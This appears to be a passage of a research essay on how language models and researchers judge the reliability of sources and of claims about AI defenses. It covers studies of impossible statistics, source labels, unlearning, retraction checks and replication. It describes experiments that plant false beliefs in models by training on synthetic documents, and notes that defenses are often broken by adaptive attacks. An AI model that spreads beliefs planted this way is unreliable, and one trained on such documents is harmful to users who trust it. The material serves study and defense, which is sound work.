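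Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on research papers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They gave 12 models pairs of papers with the same content but different journals or conferences attached, and asked which to recommend. Models chose papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reviewers know little about computer vision. When the researchers replaced a venue's name with its h5-index, a measure based on citations to its recent papers, the models consistently favored higher scores. In a separate test with news articles, telling models not to favor any source did little to change their choices.

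*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that all 12 models it tested favored items from arXiv and disfavored Reddit, Facebook and YouTube. Favoring arXiv over Reddit may be reasonable, because most Reddit posts are not research. But it gives an unreviewed paper an advantage over a forum post that correctly criticizes it.

### Impossible statistics

A source can also look reliable because of how it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four people estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One, an analyst, often disagreed with the others. The researchers varied whether the analyst gave a bare number, described a suitable method, added valid or impossible statistics, or used irrelevant jargon. The models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B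 and OLMo 3.1.

In one version, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width. When the researchers asked the models to review the analyst's claim by itself, each model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In a marketing example, the error was a p-value too small for the test to produce, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time.

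Pradhan and Goley then measured how far the analyst moved each model's own estimate when the other sources were present:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. In one case, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "Something seems off", then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives a reliance score of about 0.8 to 0.9.

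Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a suitable method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Impossible statistics should not have increased it at all, and arguably should have reduced it. Irrelevant jargon had little effect on the estimates, so the models distinguished between suitable and unsuitable methods but mostly failed to check the numbers.

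Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. They conclude that none of these made the models selective, because any model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since one prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43 but on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, the same prompt reduced both by about the same amount. A checklist naming the exact errors even made two of the open-weight models rely more on the impossible statistics.

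A model that summarized the Sabre defense paper alongside several others could miss that paper's impossible accuracy figures in the same way.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested whether 24 models, given the studies behind published medical reviews, would reach the same conclusions as the reviewers. Even the leading models failed to do so at least 37% of the time. The models handled uncertain evidence badly and were not skeptical of studies with design flaws.

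Newer models still have trouble deciding how much a result should change their answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a biological hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, and asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true. The models rated a supported hypothesis higher than an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The probabilities were usually too low, and each new result moved them further than it should have.

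The researchers improved a smaller open-weight model by rewarding it for accurate probabilities. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it still used probabilities sensibly but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Such training might therefore make a model suitably cautious about AI defenses without teaching it which ones work. Most of the team work for Edison Scientific, an AI company, but they released their data and models for others to test.

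### Ignoring unreliable text

*The SMeL Test* by Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checks whether models can ignore sources they should not use at all. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Reddit and a fan fiction site. Each document had a matching web address, and the prompts told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three of the models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

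| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the fan fiction contains an answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Use the encyclopedia's answer when the fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary from both without using facts from the fan fiction | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, nearly always chose the encyclopedia when the two sources conflicted, but it almost always repeated the fan fiction when it had nothing else. A model may also have only one source when the topic is covered by an obscure preprint and nobody else has written about it. A preprint deserves far more credit than fan fiction, so the model should usually report the result and mention that it comes from a single source.

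All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, but they did not always apply that distinction. In one case, Gemini classified fan fiction as non-factual at the start of its reasoning but later included the story's invented grant program in its summary.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting contradictory details. Gemini's error rate was 24%, compared with an average of 9.3% on the synthetic documents, and GPT-4o's also rose. The researchers suggest the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written like news. Preprints, vendor papers and conference papers look even more alike, and many use the same templates.

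### What the tests leave out

No published experiment seems to have tested whether models treat the same claim about an AI defense differently when it comes from a preprint, a vendor paper or a reviewed paper. Khan and colleagues compared journals and conferences with one another, and Schuster and colleagues used no research papers. Most of the models in these experiments are also at least a year old.

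Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write one abstract about a defense and change only the description of its source. They could separately vary whether the inventors ran a fixed or an adaptive test, and whether the model is also shown a later re-test. Scoring models only on how strongly they prefer reviewed papers would be a mistake, because many reviewed defenses have failed re-tests. A good model should change its answer a little for peer review, more for a well-run adaptive test by outsiders, and a lot for a successful attack.

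### Labels in the prompt

One simple remedy is to tell the model which text is out of date. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law side by side, in both orders, and asked which version applied.

| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages only | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the law, and a label identifying each as the original or the correction, with its date | 92.9% |

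Without labels, the models' accuracy was close to chance. The four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time, regardless of its content. With labels, these four were right 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time.

The labels were in the prompt, so the test does not show what would happen if developers added them to training data. The test was also easy, as Gracia acknowledges, because the label nearly gives away the answer. A re-test of an AI defense is seldom labeled as replacing the original result, and someone has to decide whether it does.

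Wrong labels can mislead models too. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels but left the evidence and source names unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search for more evidence followed the labels. A system that marked every peer-reviewed paper as highly reliable would therefore have made models more confident about Sabre. A specific label such as "a later team broke this defense" is safer than a general rating because a user can check it.

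### Source marks in training

Developers could instead keep the information about sources that current methods often remove from training text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn from this kind of information. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained a model on definitions of the strings and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other tag never did.

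They then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, this time without questions and answers. It learned more from the new definitions that carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model must have learned the difference in the first round of training.

The effect was small in the main experiment, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it was stronger in larger models. However, when the researchers asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this inconsistency.

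*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named sources. Researchers trained models on claims from two news outlets that disagreed about some chatbots, along with examples that matched one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

In both experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. This definition is sound only if the rest of the text is right. If dozens of surveys repeat the original figure for a defense and one re-test contradicts it, a model could learn to treat the re-test's source as unreliable.

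*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on math problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters favored the correct answer 59% of the time when the errors were random, while smaller models did no better than chance. According to the study, this preference may fail when errors are consistent with one another. Citation can produce consistent errors when many authors copy the same wrong figure from one paper.

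Evidence from training on larger collections is encouraging but less direct. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk and found that the junk reduced how much a model learned. Adding a special marker, much like a website's name, to the useful text made up for some of the loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned more efficiently when ordinary documents began with their web addresses. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, so this is not evidence that the models learned which sites to trust. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest benefit from keeping source information during training, but the benefit was for questions whose answers depend on location.

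Labeling training documents by source could also help people check a model's answers. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), researchers added an identifier to each training document and taught a model to cite the document behind an answer. This worked when they also varied the training text. A user needs that citation to know which document to check for a retraction or re-test.

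Warnings inside training documents seem to work less well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks and usually defended it when challenged, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Documents that carried a warning still changed the model's answers, and the warning weakened the effect only for the most obviously false claims. The claim that a certain filter stops 98% of attacks is technical and plausible, so a warning attached to it might do little. But few weak results appear in anywhere near 40,000 documents, and a warning may work better on a claim that appears only a few times in the training data.

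The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, also matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model at three learning rates on false documents, each with a tag that stated the false fact. At the lowest rate, the model accepted the false fact when the tag was present, but without the tag it was no more likely to accept it than before training. At the two higher rates, it accepted the false fact even without the tag. A developer who labels weak papers would have to check whether the model also accepts their claims when the label is absent.

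### Removing a claim after training

If a model has already learned a false claim, its developer can try to remove the claim by further training, called unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing this, SciUnlearn. Part of it covers 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in the Dolma corpus.

They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, in formats such as multiple choice and fill in the blank, and split them into two sets. They then trained the model to stop giving the right answers to one set. If the training removes the claim itself, the model should also fail the other set, which asks about the claim in different ways.

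| Model and method | Set 1 answered correctly | Set 2 answered correctly | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference on set 1 | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8% → 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, preference method on set 1 | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

Gradient difference trains a model to stop giving some answers and keep giving others. In the first row, the model lost about half its correct answers to the questions used in training but few of its answers to the other set. It had mostly learned not to answer those particular questions. The training penalized specific answers to them and didn't require the model to change its answers to differently worded questions.

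The second row used a method that trains a model to disfavor certain answers. Performance fell on both sets, as expected if the claims had been removed, but the model also lost much of its general knowledge and got worse at questions about earlier research that the retracted papers cited. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress surface patterns. The results varied somewhat, since training OLMo on set 2 also reduced its exact answers on set 1 from 87.9% to 54.9%. But no method reliably removed the claims while leaving everything else intact.

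Even perfect unlearning would remove a false claim without training the model to reject it, so the model may accept the claim again as soon as a search returns the original paper.

### Retraction checks in retrieval

A more direct option for retrieval tools is to look up each paper's status before passing it to the model. Crossref, which registers DOIs, already distributes the Retraction Watch database, and OpenAlex marks retracted papers in its own records. Gracia found that OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, though it may miss a larger share of recent retractions. The poor results of the three research tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested in 2025 also suggest that tools don't always use the available data well.

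A retraction check would miss many of the ways a weak claim spreads. It needs to match the document to a record, which is hard for a saved PDF or a copy on a personal website. It would normally pass a news article or survey that repeats a retracted finding, because nobody has retracted the article or survey itself. It would also flag few of the papers that proposed AI defenses that were later broken, since journals and conferences rarely retract them.

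A more useful check for an AI defense would be to search for later papers that cite it and report attacks on it. The model would then have to weigh the original paper against the later ones, and prompting it to consider their reliability may not be enough. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged the trustworthiness of its retrieved documents before revising its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

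Given the findings on repetition, the tool could also group retrieved articles that take a figure from the same paper and tell the model that they amount to one piece of evidence. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is much harder with real documents than with the identical tables they used. Following the references would help, but many news articles and blog posts have none.

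### Deleting weak papers or labeling them

Developers who find a weak paper in a training corpus can delete it or keep it with a label. Deletion does not depend on the model learning what a label means. It is probably the better choice for nonsense papers and paper-mill products, which few people will ask about.

Deleting a paper from the training data is a worse choice when its result is well known and has failed. If the data never mentions defensive distillation, users cannot learn from the model that it failed. Deleting the paper would also leave in place the surveys and articles that repeat its figure, often without the details a reader needs to judge it. And deleting every retracted paper would remove some true findings.

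Labeling keeps this information, but the evidence that it works is much stronger for labels in prompts than for labels in training data. Gracia suggests that dataset builders add a field linking each text to its correction, which would let them drop, replace or flag the text. For a broken defense, a developer could also put the re-test's result next to the original figure, so that the model is rarely trained on one without the other. None of these experiments included this pairing. A direct test would be to train one copy of a small model on a corpus without the failed defenses and another on a corpus with the annotated papers, then ask both whether each defense works.

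Until someone runs that test, a reasonable policy would be to delete fabricated papers, annotate failed results that people still discuss, and have retrieval tools supply the correction when a user asks. These measures work only if somebody has found the problem, so a defense that nobody has re-tested would stay in the corpus with its original figure and no label.

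## How a researcher can weigh a doubtful result

A researcher deciding whether to rely on an AI defense often has only the inventors' paper, some later papers that mention the defense, and perhaps one re-test. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps the researcher work out how much each should count.

### The odds calculation

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

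new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 20% of published defenses are sound, meaning they stop the attackers they are claimed to stop. A new defense passes a fixed test, then an adaptive test run by an independent team. For each test, the likelihood ratio is the chance that a sound defense passes divided by the chance that an unsound one passes.

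| Evidence | Chance of this if the defense is sound | Chance of this if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Passes a fixed test | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| Passes an independent adaptive test | 90% | 15% | 6 | 67% |

Passing the fixed test raises the probability that the defense is sound only slightly, because most unsound defenses pass it too. If the defense had failed the adaptive test, the likelihood ratio would have been 10 ÷ 85, or about 0.12, and the probability would have dropped from 25% to about 4%.

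The starting figure also matters. If only 5% of published defenses were sound, the same two passes would raise the probability to 7% and then 30%. If half were sound, they would raise it to 58% and then 89%. Nobody knows the right figure, because researchers did not choose at random which defenses to re-test, though they broke most of the ones they chose.

A researcher can also easily count a pass twice. Nearly all published defenses have passed their inventors' own tests, so a starting probability taken from re-tests of published defenses already accounts for that pass. If the 20% came from such re-tests, it should stay at 20% until somebody else tests the defense.

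### Counting tests instead of papers

Suppose ten later papers cite the fixed test without testing the defense themselves. These papers would probably contain the same sentences whether or not the defense was sound, so each citation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the probability stays at 25%. A reader who counted the original result and the ten citations as eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 1.36 eleven times and reach about 88%, well above the 67% that a real adaptive test would justify.

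Many sources fall somewhere between repeating a result and testing it independently. Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if, once we know whether a defense is sound, one test result doesn't help predict the other. Two tests that share attacks, code or data usually don't meet this condition. The ratio for the second test should then compare how often sound and unsound defenses pass it after passing the first. If those rates were 98% for sound defenses and 95% for unsound ones, a second pass would raise the probability that a defense is sound from 25% to only 26%. Someone who retests a defense with its inventors' evaluation code can also repeat a bug in that code, such as the one that produced the false figures for the Sabre defense.

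Reviewers can also miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. Using more than one system helped, but their catches were partly correlated, and the seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Several favorable AI reviews of a defense paper would therefore be weak evidence that the defense's inventors had reported every attack that worked.

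### Adaptive tests and replications

An adaptive test by outsiders is the best evidence of whether an AI defense works, since such tests have broken many defenses that earlier tests had not. An adaptive test by the defense's inventors deserves less weight, as the 2020 re-tests showed. To use illustrative numbers again, if 90% of sound defenses and 60% of unsound ones pass their inventors' adaptive tests, a pass raises the probability that a defense is sound from 25% to about 34%.

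Readers can partly judge such a test from the paper. Carlini and colleagues recommend that every defense paper define a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, a claim may be impossible to refute, or easy to refute with an attack the defense was never meant to stop. The paper should also explain which attacks seem most likely to beat the defense and report what happened when the inventors tried them.

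A replication, in which another team repeats the original experiment, checks the measurement but may not check the conclusion. If a second team runs the same fixed set of attacks on a weak defense, it will probably get the same 98%.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers on topics of personal interest without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Raff counted an attempt as a success if it confirmed at least three-quarters of a paper's claims. The other 93 papers were not necessarily wrong, because some failures may have come from a missing detail in the paper or a mistake in the attempt.

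The largest recent evidence comes from the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 journal papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, and the effects were less than half as large as in the originals. The same program also reran papers' original analyses and analyzed the same data in other reasonable ways. Papers that passed one kind of check were only slightly more likely to pass another, so there may be no simple shortcut for judging a paper. Expert judgment still helped, since two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate with 76% and 78% accuracy. Three automated methods did not predict replication consistently.

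AI agents have made replication much cheaper, but their failures are hard to interpret. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and trained models, and the best rate without code was 15%. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common error was implementing the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. A failure here is therefore weak evidence against a paper. The study did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might have done better.

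Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* also describes an effort in which people used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. Automated judging confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers. That is a low bar, because participants extracted about 16 claims per paper. Only 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully, and 23% had at least one claim falsified or contested. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single successful or failed attempt should not settle whether a result holds.

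### Released code and data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data, but only 33% of those with data alone.

These percentages represent six of seven papers with code and five of fifteen without it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The team stopped work on each paper after 40 hours, and lack of time contributed to seven of the ten failures among papers without code. The study is therefore stronger evidence that having the code speeds up reproduction than that papers with code are more often correct.

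*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies the two percentages to AI papers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how reproducible the field has become. It gives the counts and calculates upper and lower bounds, but someone who saw only the final estimate might not realize that it depends on 22 old papers.

Raff found no significant link between whether a paper's code was released and whether the paper could be reproduced without that code. Authors who share code may therefore be no better at describing their methods than those who don't. For AI defenses, the main benefit of released code is that other people can attack the defense, so a reader should give extra credit for code mainly when somebody has used it to attempt an attack.

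### Conflicts of interest

A company that sells a defense can choose tests that its product will pass and leave the others unreported. Suppose companies would therefore publish a favorable test for 98% of sound products and 90% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.09, and a favorable paper would raise the probability that a product is sound from 20% to only 21%.

A company's favorable paper about its own product would be evidence against the product only if companies with weak products published such papers more often than companies with strong ones. Companies have an interest in reporting success, so a company's admission that its own product failed deserves more weight than usual.

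No study seems to compare how often vendors' and universities' AI defenses survive re-tests, so how much to discount vendors' results is a guess. Vendors' published results could mislead in the same way as the antidepressant trials described earlier, which drug companies run to win approval for their products. Each published trial could have been accurate, but the record as a whole was misleading because most of the negative results were missing.

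Besides funding, a researcher can look for any access the authors had to models, data or computing power that outsiders lack. Navaie would have authors disclose this too. Even an honest company's result is hard to correct if nobody else can repeat the test.

### Peer review and venue

Acceptance by a conference is some evidence that other experts would approve of a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with 35% if they had accepted papers at random. A paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

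Acceptance is weaker evidence that a paper is right, because reviewers also judge how new and interesting it is. One committee accepted four papers that the conference eventually rejected for what it considered fatal flaws. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Honors add little evidence that a result is correct. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 of the papers for special presentation but agreed on only three. Schaeffer and colleagues list prize-winning papers that other researchers later contested, including one on privacy that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

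Reviewers also miss many errors in the papers they accept. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published machine learning papers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers then examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor, but in 24% of ICLR papers and 31% of NeurIPS papers, the checker flagged at least one that might affect how readers understand the results. In another test, it missed 40% of the errors the researchers had planted, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

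Estimating a likelihood ratio for peer review would require comparing accepted papers with similar rejected ones to see which are more often right, and none of these studies does that. Raff found no significant relationship between a paper's venue and whether it could be reproduced, though a modest one might not show up in a sample of 255 papers. Many reviewed defenses also failed when they were re-tested. Together, these findings suggest that acceptance should only slightly change a reader's estimate of whether a result is right.

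### Corrections and silence

A published attack that works is strong evidence against a defense, especially if the attackers release their code. The absence of an attack is harder to interpret, because few people may have tried.

Suppose the defense in the earlier example has passed its fixed test, which puts the probability that it works at 25%, and that anyone who breaks it will publish the attack. If there was only a 10% chance that anyone ran an independent adaptive test, the absence of a published attack raises the probability to 27%. If there was a 90% chance, it raises the probability to 57%. Several years without a published attack are therefore some evidence that a famous defense with public code works, but very little evidence that an obscure one does.

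A high citation count can be useful evidence only because it makes it more likely that a capable attacker has looked at the result, not because the citations confirm it.

### The dispute over unreviewed work

Some researchers would give unreviewed work very little weight. Most readers cannot check a technical paper themselves, and peer review lets experts demand changes before publication. Anonymous reviewers can criticize a paper without offending a colleague or funder. Comments on a forum post often come from people who share the author's outlook, and the author can ignore them. Giving unreviewed work little weight would also encourage authors to submit their work for review.

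Others reply that review is slow and, as the failed defenses show, misses too much. NeurIPS 2021 released its decisions four months after the submission deadline, and a rejected paper has to start again elsewhere. Beygelzimer and colleagues themselves conclude that rejection should not discourage authors too much. Readers who ignored preprints would also miss many early warnings, including most reports that a reviewed defense had failed.

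It seems to be a mistake to trust all unreviewed papers less by the same amount. An unreviewed paper with a working attack and code that anyone can run is better evidence than a reviewed paper with a fixed test. But there is a strong case for giving an unreviewed result less weight when it is hard to check. If a preprint depends on private data or on statistics that few of its readers understand, expert review may be the only scrutiny it gets.

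The consequences of a mistake matter as well. Someone who hears an unconfirmed warning need not believe it to act on it. Checking is worthwhile if:

probability that the warning is right × loss that checking would prevent > cost of checking

A check that costs $2,000 and could prevent a $200,000 loss is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. A claim that a system is safe to release needs a much higher chance of being right, because acting on it removes other precautions.

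This reasoning justifies checking a warning, but not repeating it as fact. The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks was also a warning, and it would have done no harm as a reason for people to check their own incident records. People who cited it as a measurement spread an unsupported number.

### Proposed standards of evidence

Two recent proposals would require authors to supply more of the evidence that readers need. One, by Navaie, is a code of eight principles for AI safety research. Its requirements include releasing code and data, reporting failures as well as successes, matching the strength of each claim to its support, and keeping a list of known uncertainties. The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label conjectures and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure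 would need an independent replication or an adversarial test, and a claim used to justify releasing a system would have to meet all eight principles.

The code allows secrecy where publication would be dangerous or reveal trade secrets. Authors could redact material, share it only with vetted outsiders or delay its release. A committee with at least one outside member would have to record the reason for the secrecy and set a date or condition for reconsidering it.

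One objection is that if only one company followed the code, it would lose time and money to its competitors. Navaie accepts this and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators impose the requirements on everyone. Funders, for example, could spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Another objection is that authors would learn to tick boxes. Navaie proposes auditing papers at random and choosing some major claims by lottery for independent testing, which seems likely to work better than adding another form.

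A more basic problem, which Navaie acknowledges, is that nobody knows whether papers that score well on the code are more reliable. In a trial on eight influential papers, a second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the ratings. This is modest evidence that people can apply the code consistently, but not that it picks out true results. The write-up also describes scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, although its own table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups.

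The other proposal is narrower. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want the conference to set rules for papers that argue a highly capable model is safe enough or that its risks are under control. Authors would list each such claim, describe the exact system and conditions they tested, and place the claim in one of three tiers.

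| Tier | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Private access for approved reviewers, and a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why nobody outside can review the evidence | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

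In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to its checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven outside experts would review confidential evidence for at most five papers. Labels on accepted papers and penalties for breaking the rules would follow in the third year.

One objection Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. They reply that outside experts can examine it in private, as they already do with medical records and newly discovered software flaws. This is convincing where suitable experts exist, but NeurIPS would have as much trouble finding independent ones as the planned alignment journal would. The proposal would shrink the pool further by excluding anyone who had collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years.

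They are less convincing on whether strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. They argue that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing to share evidence even in private is a reason for doubt. But a company can publish on its own website instead, and major international reports have already relied on unreviewed papers about safety cases.

The proposal also would not catch the most common failure described here. The inventors of a defense could release every prompt and script from a fixed test and earn the label "Publicly Reproducible", even if the defense would fail against an attacker who adapted to it. Navaie's requirement for a hostile test would help more. The NeurIPS rules would also cover only highly capable models and dangerous abilities, so they would not apply to most of the image classifier defenses that failed re-tests.

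### Tracing and citing a claim

A researcher can avoid passing on a weak result without new rules. For an ordinary claim about a defense, the following steps should usually take less than an hour.

1. Write down the claim as you intend to use it, including the number, the system and the kind of attack.
2. Follow the citation to the document that contains the measurement. If it leads to a survey or news article, follow that source's own citation and continue until you reach a test or run out of references.
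3. Read the methods and tables as well as the abstract. Note who ran the test, how they chose the attacks and how many cases they used, and check that any totals add up.
4. Look for later versions, retraction notices and withdrawals. Then search the papers that cite the original for words such as "attack", "bypass" and "re-evaluation".
5. Count the independent tests, ignoring papers that only repeat a result.
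6. Write the sentence to match what you found, and cite the document with the measurement.

Skipping the second step can spread errors that are easy to avoid. Bianchi and colleagues describe an ICLR paper that gave the size of another team's dataset as 30 million pairs, when it was about 0.3 million. Anyone who cited that paper for the dataset's size would have repeated the mistake.

A researcher can also check what a test was meant to show. Carlini and colleagues discuss a 2017 paper that tested defenses against attackers who did not know the defenses existed. Its authors chose such weak attackers only to show that some defenses failed even against them. They now regret not saying so explicitly, and they discourage others from citing the paper to justify testing against such attackers alone.

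Software can do some of the work of checking citations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer that fetches cited papers and compares them with the claims that rely on them. But on machine learning papers, it was no better at finding citation errors than the best single language model. A researcher should still open the source before relying on an automated check.

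For the imaginary defense that blocked 98% of attacks, the final sentence could take any of these forms:

| What the search found | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| Only the inventors' fixed test | "Its inventors report that it blocked 98% of a fixed set of attacks. We found no independent adaptive test." |
| An adaptive test by the inventors | "It also withstood adaptive attacks designed by its inventors." |
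| An adaptive test that it survived | "An independent team that knew how the defense worked broke it in 4% of attempts." |
| A successful attack | "It blocked 98% of a fixed set of attacks, but a later adaptive attack succeeded 90% of the time." |
| No original measurement | "Several articles give a figure of 98%, but we could not find a test that supports it." |

If the figure has no traceable source and the argument does not need it, the best choice is to leave it out.
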